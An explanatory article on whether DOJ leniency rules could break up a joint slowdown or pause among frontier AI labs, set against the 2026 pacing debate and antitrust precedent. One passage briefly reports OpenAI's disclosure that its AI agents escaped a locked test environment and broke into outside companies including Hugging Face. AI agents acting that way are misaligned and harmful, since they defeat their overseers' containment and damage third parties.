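# Corporate leniency programs and the stability of a joint AI pause

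## Cartels, leniency and the AI slowdown talks of 2026

A cartel is an agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or limit output. A corporate leniency program is an antitrust authority's standing offer to spare the first cartel member that reports the others and cooperates from criminal charges or fines. Most cartels are secret and the evidence is in their members' files, so authorities offer immunity in exchange for it. The offer also gives each member a reason to distrust the rest. During 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies began to argue in public that their industry should slow down, and some wanted to coordinate the slowdown. If an agreement to do so were a crime, AI companies could seek leniency too, and the first to leave the agreement and report the others might be the only one to escape punishment.

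### What antitrust law forbids

Competitors can often earn more by agreeing not to compete. If four cement makers each cut production by a fifth, the price goes up and all four may profit at their customers' expense. But each would profit even more if the other three cut back while it secretly sold extra at the higher price. So cartels tend to be unstable even when no authority is investigating them, and their members work hard to monitor each other.

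The main American antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its Section 1 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a violation requires an agreement. A cement maker that shuts a kiln for its own reasons does not violate Section 1. Because almost every business contract restrains trade a little, courts have long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the harms and benefits to competition. They treat a small group of agreements as per se illegal, condemning them without examining their actual effects or justifications.

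Price-fixing among competitors belongs to that group. An agreement to limit output ordinarily does too, as the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), quoting the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*. In that case, however, the Court applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football games, because teams cannot stage a season without agreeing on some things. The NCAA, the college sports association that had imposed the cap, still lost. The rule of reason also doesn't allow a defendant to justify a restraint with just any good cause. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work, the Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks AI companies would have trouble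 with the same precedent.

A violation of Section 1 can be a felony. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and by long-standing policy it prosecutes only agreements that are per se illegal. A convicted company faces a fine of up to $100 million, sometimes more, and a convicted executive faces up to ten years in prison. The Department, the Federal Trade Commission (the other federal antitrust agency), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil suits, which can challenge agreements under either test. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their proven loss, known as treble damages. Leniency is a promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute, so a company that risks only a civil suit has no criminal charge to seek immunity from.

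The US Department of Justice began its leniency program in 1978. Prosecutors at first had wide discretion over whether to grant immunity, and few companies risked applying. The Department overhauled the program in 1993. A company that comes forward before any investigation and meets the published conditions now gets immunity automatically, as do its cooperating executives. The changes also made leniency possible after an investigation had started. Only one company per cartel can receive leniency, so a member that suspects another may confess has good reason to apply first. The European Union and many other jurisdictions later adopted their own programs.

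### Pausing, pacing and acting alone

A pause is an agreement among AI developers to stop or limit training or release for a time. The best-known proposal came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all labs to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed but, as Felstead notes, no lab paused. In 2026 the labs preferred the term "pacing", which means slowing the rate at which models become more capable without halting training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguished the two in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under pacing, he wrote, companies would keep training and making technical progress, but would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

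That difference is large for engineers and investors but may matter less under antitrust law. Felstead describes output restrictions as agreements to limit the production, development or availability of products, and a shared ceiling on the rate of improvement limits development even if every data center stays in use. Whether the companies agreed at all is a clearer dividing line between lawful and doubtful conduct. A lab that decides on its own to slow down, even under heavy public pressure, has made no agreement and raises little concern under Section 1.

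The boundary between independent action and agreement leaves much room for dispute. Firms may lawfully watch their rivals and follow them. If Google learns that OpenAI has slowed down and concludes that it can now do the same without falling behind, both have acted independently. They have an agreement if each slows because the other promised to, but the two situations can look identical from outside. An essay that Anthropic published in June 2026 came close to this boundary by saying that the company would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. That statement of policy binds nobody, but if a rival had replied "so would we" and both had then stopped, a plaintiff would have had some basis for a case.

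Pausing alone is legally safe, but Anthropic conceded that a lone pause would mostly change which company leads. A stable pause needs commitments, notice to the other labs, verification and some penalty for leaving, and Felstead points out that these same features prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. They would also give a lab that wanted to report the others plenty of documents to use as evidence.

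### From the July statement to the second essay

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. About a week earlier, on July 21, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signers wanted the means to slow down later and were not calling for a slower pace now. An early count found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind. Amodei signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the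 statement as companies. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signer, said that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

In an essay of September 12, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed how a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do catastrophic damage. Amodei therefore asked for more, in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government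 support, and asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver.

According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. These posts commit the companies to very little. Altman was the most specific, saying that OpenAI would match the commitment on outside evaluators, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement but named no limits that their companies would observe.

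Two days later Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting. In the post, quoted in Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), he also said that pacing was not stopping, and that OpenAI now wrote explicit safety cases before training runs it expected to raise capability significantly. A company can write safety cases by itself, but on September 15 OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane compared this to safety cooperation among airlines and did not think it required a waiver. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had commented by the time the story ran.

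Lehane's remark established that the three companies were in contact about safety, but not that they had discussed how fast to go, just as airlines can share safety data without agreeing to fly fewer planes. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said the same day that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, though Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion. On September 18 four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleging that the exchange of public statements had itself formed an illegal agreement, as Stan (2026) recounts in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

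On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the only document the rival companies signed together. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's terms: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. The terms do not limit training, release or the rate of progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"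 crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The regular meetings may matter most for antitrust, since they give competitors a standing reason to discuss how they develop their products.

The accord did not settle the legal question of whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities counted as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors that question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

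Amodei returned to the subject on November 30, this time with proposals for legislation, including a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing more generally. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is in some tension with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did, although one can want the option of a pause without wanting to use it now.

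The company's own new measures were, in Amodei's words, "voluntary and unilateral". For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. The waiting period that Amodei wants in law is longer, at 60 to 90 days. Critics found the offer tiny, and the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that its inadequacy left him nearly speechless. The offer raises no antitrust problem, since no part of it depends on what a competitor does.

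As of early December 2026, the joint pause that leniency might break up is still hypothetical. The companies have jointly signed up to controls, audits and meetings. Their leaders have endorsed pacing in general terms, and individual labs have adopted their own measures. The *Buist* plaintiffs allege that the companies' public statements already amount to an agreement on pace, which they would have to prove.

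### How leniency could undo a joint pause

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. All may be safer if everyone slows down, but a lab that slows alone loses ground to the rest. A joint pause is meant to solve that problem. In the story that gave the dilemma its name, police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a better deal for testifying against the other. Both talk, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Leniency programs deliberately put cartel members in that position. If the pause agreement were criminal, the labs that signed it would face a second prisoner's dilemma, over whether to report one another.

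Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A joint pause is an offense that leniency covers.
2. The first lab to report does better than it would by staying in the pause or by leaving quietly.
3. Each lab fears that another will report first.
4. A report ends the pause.

The first legal premise holds only if prosecutors would regard the pause as the kind of agreement they charge as a crime. A risk of being sued is not enough. The argument is also stronger if the pause is at least partly secret, because prosecutors grant immunity in exchange for information, and a lab has little to offer if its chief executive has already announced the whole arrangement on social media.

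A lab in a joint pause can stay in it, leave quietly or report it to the antitrust authorities. The option of leaving quietly is easy to overlook. A lab that simply resumes training already gets the commercial gain from defecting, but it has no leniency for the months in which it took part, and any of the labs it left could now report it. Reporting would secure that leniency and make trouble for its rivals. It would also give private plaintiffs an admission, and could end the slowdown. Whereas a cement maker that reports its cartel gives up illegal profits, a lab that joined the pause because it thought its own technology dangerous would give up some protection against a catastrophe.

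Fear can lead a lab to report even when greed does not. A lab might prefer that nobody ever report and still go to the authorities as soon as it suspects another lab is about to, because reporting second is so much worse than reporting first. The third premise therefore depends on what the labs believe about one another, and Berkowitz described them in September as companies with years of feuds behind them that rarely agree on anything. The same fear could also keep labs from joining a pause in the first place. Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from cooperating even when cooperation is demonstrably beneficial. A general counsel who expects a partner to report may advise against signing, and leniency would then have prevented a pause even though no lab had applied for it.

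As for the fourth premise, lawyers for the remaining labs would surely tell them to drop the agreement once an investigation began. Each lab could still choose to go slowly on its own, or Congress could order all of them to. It is harder to separate the effect of leniency from that of ordinary defection. If one frontier lab resumes training, competitive pressure may lead the others to resume too, whether or not anyone has called the Justice Department. In that case the pause would have failed without leniency. Leniency causes the failure only if it prompts a departure that would not otherwise have happened, or if the other labs could have kept up the pause after a departure without it.

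## What the Justice Department offers the first company to report

The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department prosecutes cartels and runs the leniency program. It publishes the program's conditions in *7-3.000*, a chapter of the Justice Manual, the department's public handbook for federal prosecutors. It also explains how it interprets them in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQs), last revised in January 2023. The offer of immunity is simple, but its conditions are complicated, and several leave the Division to judge whether the company has met them.

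### The fines a successful applicant avoids

The usual maximum fine for a company is $100 million, but a general federal sentencing statute allows up to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost. If the company goes to trial, prosecutors who want more than $100 million have to prove the gain or loss to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. At the trial of AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of LCD panels, the jury found that the conspirators had gained at least $500 million, and in 2012 the judge fined the company $500 million.

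Most companies plead guilty instead, and then the federal Sentencing Guidelines largely determine the fine. The Guidelines start from 20 percent of the company's sales in the affected market and multiply it by a factor that depends on the company's size, the seniority of the people involved and whether it cooperated. For a cement maker with more than 5,000 employees whose senior managers fixed the price of $500 million worth of cement, the base fine is $100 million. Before any credit for cooperation, the factor ranges from 2 to 4, so the fine would be between $200 million and $400 million.

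In 1999 Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay $500 million for its part in the vitamin cartel of the 1990s, and BASF agreed to pay $225 million. Rhône-Poulenc, which had received leniency, paid no criminal fine.

Leniency protects a company only against antitrust charges, and it binds only the Antitrust Division. In a footnote to an earlier model letter for applicants, the Department of Justice disclaimed any effect on its other components. PYMNTS's *The Department's Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policy Changes* points out that prosecutors in those components could, at least in theory, charge an applicant with different offenses. Something close to this happened to UBS, which had received conditional immunity from the Antitrust Division for collusion in currency markets. In 2015 the Department's Criminal Division cited the bank's currency trading as a reason to cancel an earlier settlement over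 interest-rate benchmarks, and UBS pleaded guilty to wire fraud and paid $203 million. An applicant must also compensate the cartel's victims, although a separate statute can reduce what the applicant pays private plaintiffs.

### From the marker to the final letter

A company that asks for leniency (the applicant) usually begins by requesting a marker, which holds first place in line while it investigates its own conduct. Its lawyers send an email or leave a voice mail, using the contact details on the Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* page. They must report that they have found some information suggesting a criminal antitrust violation, describe the conduct in general terms, and name the client. They must also identify the industry or product precisely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available. While one applicant holds a marker, nobody else can get one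 for the same conspiracy. A company whose lawyers call an hour later will learn that first place is taken, and can guess that another member of the conspiracy has applied.

In the third quarter of 2026, Daniel Glad, the acting head of the Division's criminal enforcement, urged companies to seek a marker without waiting to complete an internal investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). A marker commonly lasts 30 days at first, and the Division can extend it if the company is making progress.

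During that time the applicant's lawyers interview employees and search files. They then make a proffer, an account of what the company's witnesses and documents would show. The proffer is often oral and phrased hypothetically. Under the earlier model letter, these disclosures by counsel did not waive attorney-client privilege. Once the company has supplied enough information, the Division treats the marker as "perfected" and moves to a conditional leniency letter.

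The conditional letter is the first grant of leniency. In return, the company must continue to hand over documents, make its employees available and help prosecutors build cases against the other members. According to JD Supra, the 2022 model letter also bars an applicant from any public statement, in court or elsewhere, that contradicts its acceptance of responsibility. An AI lab that had reported a pause as a crime could hardly keep telling Congress that the pause was lawful.

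The Division issues the final letter once the company has met its obligations and the Division has verified the company's claims about its eligibility. It normally waits until the investigation and any resulting prosecutions are over, which can take years. In the meantime, the Division can still withdraw its promise, although the company has already confessed to a felony in exchange for it.

### Type A and Type B

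Type A leniency is for a company that reports before the Division has information about the conduct from any other source. Type B is for a company that reports later or otherwise falls short of Type A. Under either type the applicant must:

- report the illegal activity promptly after discovering it;
- report its own part with candor and completeness, in a confession that is truly a corporate act and more than the separate confessions of a few employees;
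- give timely, truthful, continuing and complete cooperation;
- use its best efforts to compensate the victims, remedy the harm and improve its compliance program;
- not have coerced anyone else into taking part, and clearly not have been the leader or originator.

The remaining terms differ.

| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the company reports | Before the Division has begun an investigation | Before or after an investigation begins |
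| What the Division may already have | No information about the illegal activity from any other source | Information, but not yet evidence that it thinks likely to produce a sustainable conviction of the applicant |
| Place in line | No separate test, since no other source can have come first | Must be the first to qualify |
| Cooperation | Throughout the investigation | Must also advance the investigation |
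| Fairness | No test | Leniency must not be unfair to others, considering the nature of the offense, the applicant's role and criminal record, and the timing |
| Current directors, officers and employees | No charges if they cooperate | Protection at the Division's sole discretion |

A Type B applicant takes a much larger risk. It cannot see the Division's evidence, so it does not know whether prosecutors could already convict it, a judgment they make in their "sole discretion". If they decide that they could, the company has identified itself and gets no leniency. A company confident of Type A still has to worry about whether it reported promptly and about its own role in the cartel, but the Division should not yet have any evidence.

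The bar on leaders is narrower than it sounds. The Division emphasizes in its FAQs that the policy refers to "the" leader and "the" originator. If two companies ran the cartel together, neither was its single leader and both remain eligible. The exclusion mostly applies to a lone ringleader, or to a dominant company that forced smaller ones to join. This reading helps prosecutors, because a broad exclusion would turn away the companies that know most. The word "clearly" widens the exclusion somewhat, because a company whose role is in doubt cannot easily prove that it clearly was not in charge.

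### Prompt reporting and the 2022 revision

The Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* of 1993, which the Antitrust Division has since rescinded, did not require prompt reporting. A company that discovered its own involvement in a cartel could end it, say nothing, and still apply for leniency if investigators turned up later. By waiting, it risked another member reporting first.

On April 4, 2022 the Division ended that strategy by making prompt reporting a condition of leniency. It also required applicants to remedy the harm and improve their compliance programs. Vaala, Seebald and Wesley of the law firm Vinson & Elkins called these the first substantive changes since 1993 in *DOJ Antitrust Division's Updates to Long-Standing Leniency Program Trigger Concern*. Jonathan Kanter, then the head of the Division, warned boards and executives in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust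 Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* that they could lose leniency by "sitting on their hands" after detecting a crime.

The Division sets no fixed number of days for prompt reporting. Under the FAQs, the applicant must prove that it reported promptly, and the Division takes into account the size and complexity of the applicant's business. A company may carry out a preliminary investigation to confirm that a violation took place. A company that learns of the violation, decides against reporting it and then changes its mind when the risk of detection rises does not meet this requirement.

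The clock starts when the company discovers the activity, which for the Division means when the board or the company's lawyers, in-house or outside, learn of it. The knowledge of the sales managers who fixed the prices does not count, and even a senior executive's participation does not necessarily mean that the company has discovered its own offense. In an ordinary cartel the people involved hide it from the legal department, so a company can take part for ten years and still report within weeks of discovery. If the lawyers helped to negotiate the agreement, as they surely would for a pause among AI labs, the Division might decide that the company discovered it at the start. The lawyers could reply that they had thought the agreement lawful, but the Division would decide whether to believe them.

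The requirement can also discourage reporting. A deadline initially pushes a hesitant company to report to the Division, but once it has passed, the company may no longer qualify for immunity, and confessing would earn it a reduced fine at best. A strict promptness rule therefore makes the first weeks of a cartel riskier for its members and might make the later years safer.

An applicant needs a concrete restitution plan to get a conditional letter, and it must pay the restitution before it gets the final letter. The Division also expects it to fix whatever let the offense happen, which may mean disciplining people, and to show that its compliance program has improved.

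### Whether the applicant must stop taking part

The fourth premise of the argument, that a report ends the pause, would be easiest to defend if an applicant had to leave its cartel at once. The 1993 policy more or less required this. Guidance reproduced by the Association of Corporate Counsel quotes the old condition that, on discovering the activity, the company "took prompt and effective action to terminate its part". The Justice Manual's current list replaces that condition with one that requires prompt reporting.

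In practice, though, an applicant should expect to stop colluding unless the Division asks it to continue. It has to use its best efforts to remedy the harm and reduce the risk of offending again, which is difficult to do while still colluding for its own profit. The older model letters also covered only acts committed before the date of the letter, so any later collusion would have been a new offense without protection.

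The Division sometimes asks the company for covert help. Even under the old rule, according to guidance reproduced by the Association of Corporate Counsel, a company could meet the withdrawal condition by telling the Division and then staying out of the cartel, without announcing its withdrawal to the other members. It could even stay in if the Division approved. In 2018 the Division added help with "affirmative investigative techniques" to the cooperation duties in its model letter. According to ACC Docket, this means covert work such as secret recordings, hidden cameras and undercover deception. Lisa Phelan, a former Division prosecutor, described one operation in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Morrison Foerster Partner Lisa Phelan on Corporate Leniency and Whistleblower Rewards*. Investigators filmed conspirators around a table comparing the bad old days of competition with the good days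 of coordination, and officers arrested the executives in their hotel rooms the next morning.

An agreement therefore need not end on the day a company reports it. The members could carry on for weeks or months while one of them recorded the others, and the agreement would probably collapse only when the investigation became visible. A company that withdraws is also not obliged to do what the agreement had prevented. A cement maker that leaves an output cartel may keep its kiln idle, as long as it makes that decision alone. The fourth premise is plausible as a prediction of what the other members' lawyers would advise, but the leniency rules do not guarantee it.

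### What the companies that come later receive

The second company to come forward can still plead guilty, cooperate and ask for a smaller fine. Division officials have described a discount of about a third off the bottom of the Guidelines range as typical for that company. For the cement maker with $500 million in affected sales, cooperating and accepting responsibility would lower the range to between $160 million and $320 million. Taking a third off the bottom would leave a fine of about $107 million, and the company would still have a criminal conviction. Later companies have less to tell prosecutors and usually get smaller discounts.

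Under the Division's Leniency Plus policy, a company that is too late to get leniency for one conspiracy can get it for a different one by reporting it, along with a further discount on its fine for the first. If the company knew about the other conspiracy and kept quiet, the Division may ask for a harsher sentence. A single investigation can therefore spread through an industry.

For many years the Division obtained a guilty plea, went to trial or brought no case. Phelan confirmed this policy and explained that, having given up prosecuting one company under leniency, the Division wanted companies to have the strongest possible incentive to be first. In 2019 the Division softened the rule, letting prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it. Some companies have since obtained deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors file charges but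 drop them if the company pays and keeps to agreed terms. The drugmaker Teva received one in 2023, with a $225 million penalty, in a case about generic drug prices. A conviction could have shut Teva out of federal health programs.

A company cannot count on this treatment. The Division still states in the Justice Manual that indicting a culpable company is typically warranted if it refuses an acceptable resolution before trial, even if it disclosed the offense and paid restitution. A company that reports itself but fails the leniency conditions is not eligible for a declination (a decision not to prosecute).

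In March 2026 the Justice Department issued a single self-disclosure policy for corporate crime that excludes antitrust. Bednar, Kavanaugh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Department of Justice Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* that a company whose disclosure narrowly misses the requirements can expect a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the Guidelines range. So a company that reports bribery a little late may avoid conviction, but one that reports a cartel a little late probably will not. This harsher treatment of the second company to report a cartel is much of the reason companies race to be first.

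### Stolt-Nielsen and whether the Division keeps its promise

The most serious test of the promise involved Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company that carried bulk chemicals in parcel tankers, which have many separate tanks. The company told the Division that it and its rivals had been dividing customers among themselves, and in January 2003 it signed a conditional leniency agreement. Two rivals, Odfjell and Jo Tankers, later pleaded guilty and paid fines of $42.5 million and $19.5 million.

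In March 2004 the Division revoked Stolt-Nielsen's leniency, the first time it had done so to any company. Prosecutors believed the company had failed the old termination condition by continuing to collude for months after its general counsel discovered the cartel in early 2002, and had therefore misrepresented itself when it signed the leniency agreement.

Stolt-Nielsen sued to prevent an indictment, and a federal district judge in Philadelphia sided with it in 2005. The appeals court reversed in 2006, holding that judges could not block the indictment and that the company would have to raise the agreement as a defense after it was charged. A grand jury indicted the company that September. In November 2007, after a hearing, a second district judge found that Stolt-Nielsen had not breached the agreement and dismissed the indictment. The Division did not appeal.

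The outcome is partly encouraging for applicants, because a court treated the agreement as binding and made the government prove a breach. But the company spent more than three years fighting the Division between the revocation and the dismissal, and it had to be indicted before it could win. In response to the loss, the Division issued model letters in 2008 in which applicants accepted the burden of proving their eligibility and agreed not to challenge a revocation in court until they had been charged. An applicant today would therefore start such a fight from a weaker position. Still, the Division had good reason never to revoke another agreement, because every revocation makes the next company's lawyers more nervous about applying.

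The 2022 revision drew a different complaint, that it was vague. Defense lawyers told Koenig (2022), in *Clarity, Confusion Collide In Antitrust Leniency Overhaul*, that the Division might have inadvertently made leniency less attractive. Richard Powers, who then ran criminal enforcement, replied that the changes followed a year of work and aimed to "minimize the unknowns" for applicants. He also conceded that earlier public statements might have caused confusion, according to Crowell & Moring's *More Boxes to Check for Leniency Applicants*. Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*, defended the Division, arguing that putting the policy into the Justice Manual made it easier to find and signaled that the changes would last.

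Hellings (2023), in *Disconnect Between DOJ Antitrust Division Prosecutors and Criminal Antitrust Bar*, argued that policy changes had weakened the program, that applications were down, and that the Division, short of cooperating witnesses, was bringing fewer cases and losing them. Criminal antitrust fines and penalties had fallen from $529 million in 2020 to $151 million in 2021, and to $2 million in 2022 by early November. These figures are weak evidence against the 2022 revision in particular, because most of the fall came in 2021, before Kanter announced it, and a cartel case usually takes years to get from a marker to a fine. The claimed drop in applications would be stronger evidence, but the Division does not regularly publish how many it receives.

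### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Division's results have since improved. It opened nearly 100 criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025 and filed 24 percent more criminal cases than the year before, according to Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, Glad could cite four consecutive wins in criminal jury trials. A strike force on public procurement is handling nearly half of the open investigations, so the increase may matter less to companies that do not bid for government contracts. Still, the threat of conviction, from which leniency protects a company, is more credible than when Hellings wrote.

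The terms of leniency may become stricter. In September 2025 Omeed Assefi, then a senior Division official, expected "material changes to the leniency program" before he left (Wilts, 2025, *US DOJ official eyes changes to antitrust leniency program*). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) thought the Division was likely to require applicants to provide testimony before grand juries and at trial. The Division revised its model corporate letters in April 2025 and issued a new one for individuals in October, but the Justice Manual contained no new testimony condition in January 2026. The Division also began offering rewards to whistleblowers in July 2025. It said the rewards did not displace leniency (Koenig, 2026, *New Whistleblower Program Adds 'Bit More Stick,' DOJ Says*), although they give employees a reason to report before their employer does.

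The officials who apply the policy have changed faster than its text. Gail Slater, the head of the Division, left abruptly in February 2026, and Assefi became acting head. In mid-2026 Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward assumed direct oversight without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Applicants have some protection against rule changes because the Division reviews each application under the policy and model letter in force when it granted the marker. But the officials who decide whether a company reported promptly, or was clearly not the leader, may not be the ones it first contacted.

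## Whether an AI pause is something a lab could report for leniency

The Antitrust Division grants leniency only for crimes. The *Criminal Enforcement* chapter of the Justice Department's Justice Manual refers to a "criminal conspiracy" under the Sherman Act without specifying kinds of agreement. But the department's website describes the corporate policy as "specifically tailored" to price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation. A joint pause does not obviously belong to any of the three, since labs that stop training for six months have not set prices, rigged bids or divided customers among themselves. If the worst they face is a civil suit, the first premise of the argument fails.

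### The case that a pause is a crime

The website's list omits agreements to limit output, but prosecutors have long treated them as a way of fixing prices. In the 1930s the major oil companies bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep it off the market. They argued that this was not price-fixing, but a jury convicted them, and in 1940 the Supreme Court reinstated the convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*. In the 1990s the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on how much each would sell and what to charge. A jury convicted three executives of Archer Daniels Midland, and the appeals court refused to apply the rule of reason to the agreement on volumes.

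A prosecutor could describe a joint limit on training in the same way. Felstead sees "considerable risk" of per se treatment in a contract to pause, because the labs would be agreeing to curtail research, development and the supply of models. The harm to customers is easy to explain to a jury. AI subscribers pay partly for improvements, and labs that have agreed to slow down can charge the same price for fewer of them. The consumers in *Buist* also allege harm to paid subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

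Prosecutors could act before that harm appeared, because the agreement itself is the offense, according to a Justice Department resource manual that Felstead quotes. A lab could therefore commit the crime by signing, before anyone had stopped a training run.

### The case for a civil suit at most

Judges have never dealt with anything quite like an AI pause, and Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. The labs would still sell all their existing models, perhaps to more customers and at lower prices, but they would be holding back better ones. Economists can predict with some confidence that restricting the supply of cement will raise its price, but it is much harder to predict how six months without training would affect the price of a chatbot.

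The closest American precedent is probably the smog case of 1969. The Justice Department alleged that the big carmakers had agreed since the 1950s not to compete in developing pollution controls, and to install new devices only on agreed dates. Like an AI pause, this was a joint limit on technical progress, but the carmakers had a much weaker justification for it than AI labs would. A grand jury had investigated, but the Department brought a civil suit instead of criminal charges, and the carmakers settled within the year. Today's prosecutors are not bound by that choice, and Congress has since turned Sherman Act violations from misdemeanors into felonies. Still, the case suggests that prosecutors do not automatically treat an agreement to slow down a technology as a crime.

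The Antitrust Division's internal manual long advised against criminal charges in some cases that looked like per se offenses, including those where the law was unsettled, the issues were truly novel, or the people involved clearly had not appreciated the consequences of their actions. The first AI pause would raise novel issues under unsettled law. The labs would find it harder to claim that they had not appreciated the consequences, since Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan reports that both remarks are now in the *Buist* complaint.

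Juries and judges have often resisted prosecutors' attempts to extend criminal antitrust law. In 2016 the Justice Department announced that it would prosecute employers who fixed wages or agreed not to hire each other's workers. It won no antitrust conviction in its first four trials on such charges, and a jury first convicted a defendant of wage-fixing in 2025. In 2023 an appeals court threw out a Sherman Act conviction for bid-rigging because the two companies were also manufacturer and distributor, a relationship the court did not think the per se rule covered. At a trial over an AI pause, the judge might well keep the safety argument from the jury, but the jurors would still know roughly why the labs had paused.

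The labs' best chance of having the pause judged under the rule of reason is to make it part of a larger project. Courts call a restriction naked if all it does is suppress competition, and ancillary if a legitimate joint venture reasonably needs it. Labs that jointly tested their models for dangerous capabilities, and agreed to hold each one back until it passed, could argue that the delay served the testing. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023, in which every lab hires the same outside auditor. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would give the labs a "colourable argument" for the rule of reason. But one lab's failed test would also oblige the others to pause, which again looks like a restriction on output.

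Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several believed existing principles could already handle genuine safety cooperation, although one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". None of those quoted mentioned criminal prosecution, but the Chamber had not asked about it, so this is only weak evidence that they thought it remote. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, but the law may allow joint testing without allowing a joint pause.

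A bare agreement to stop training could be a crime, and prosecutors would have respectable precedents for charging it. If the labs announced the pause and tied it to testing, a civil suit seems far more likely than a prosecution. But when a general counsel is deciding whether to apply for leniency, even a small chance that the chief executive goes to prison may make immunity attractive.

### Why safety is a weak defense

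The labs would struggle to defend a pause in either kind of case by arguing that it made people safer. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The Court accepted that bad engineering was dangerous, but held that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad", and that an industry wanting special treatment should ask Congress.

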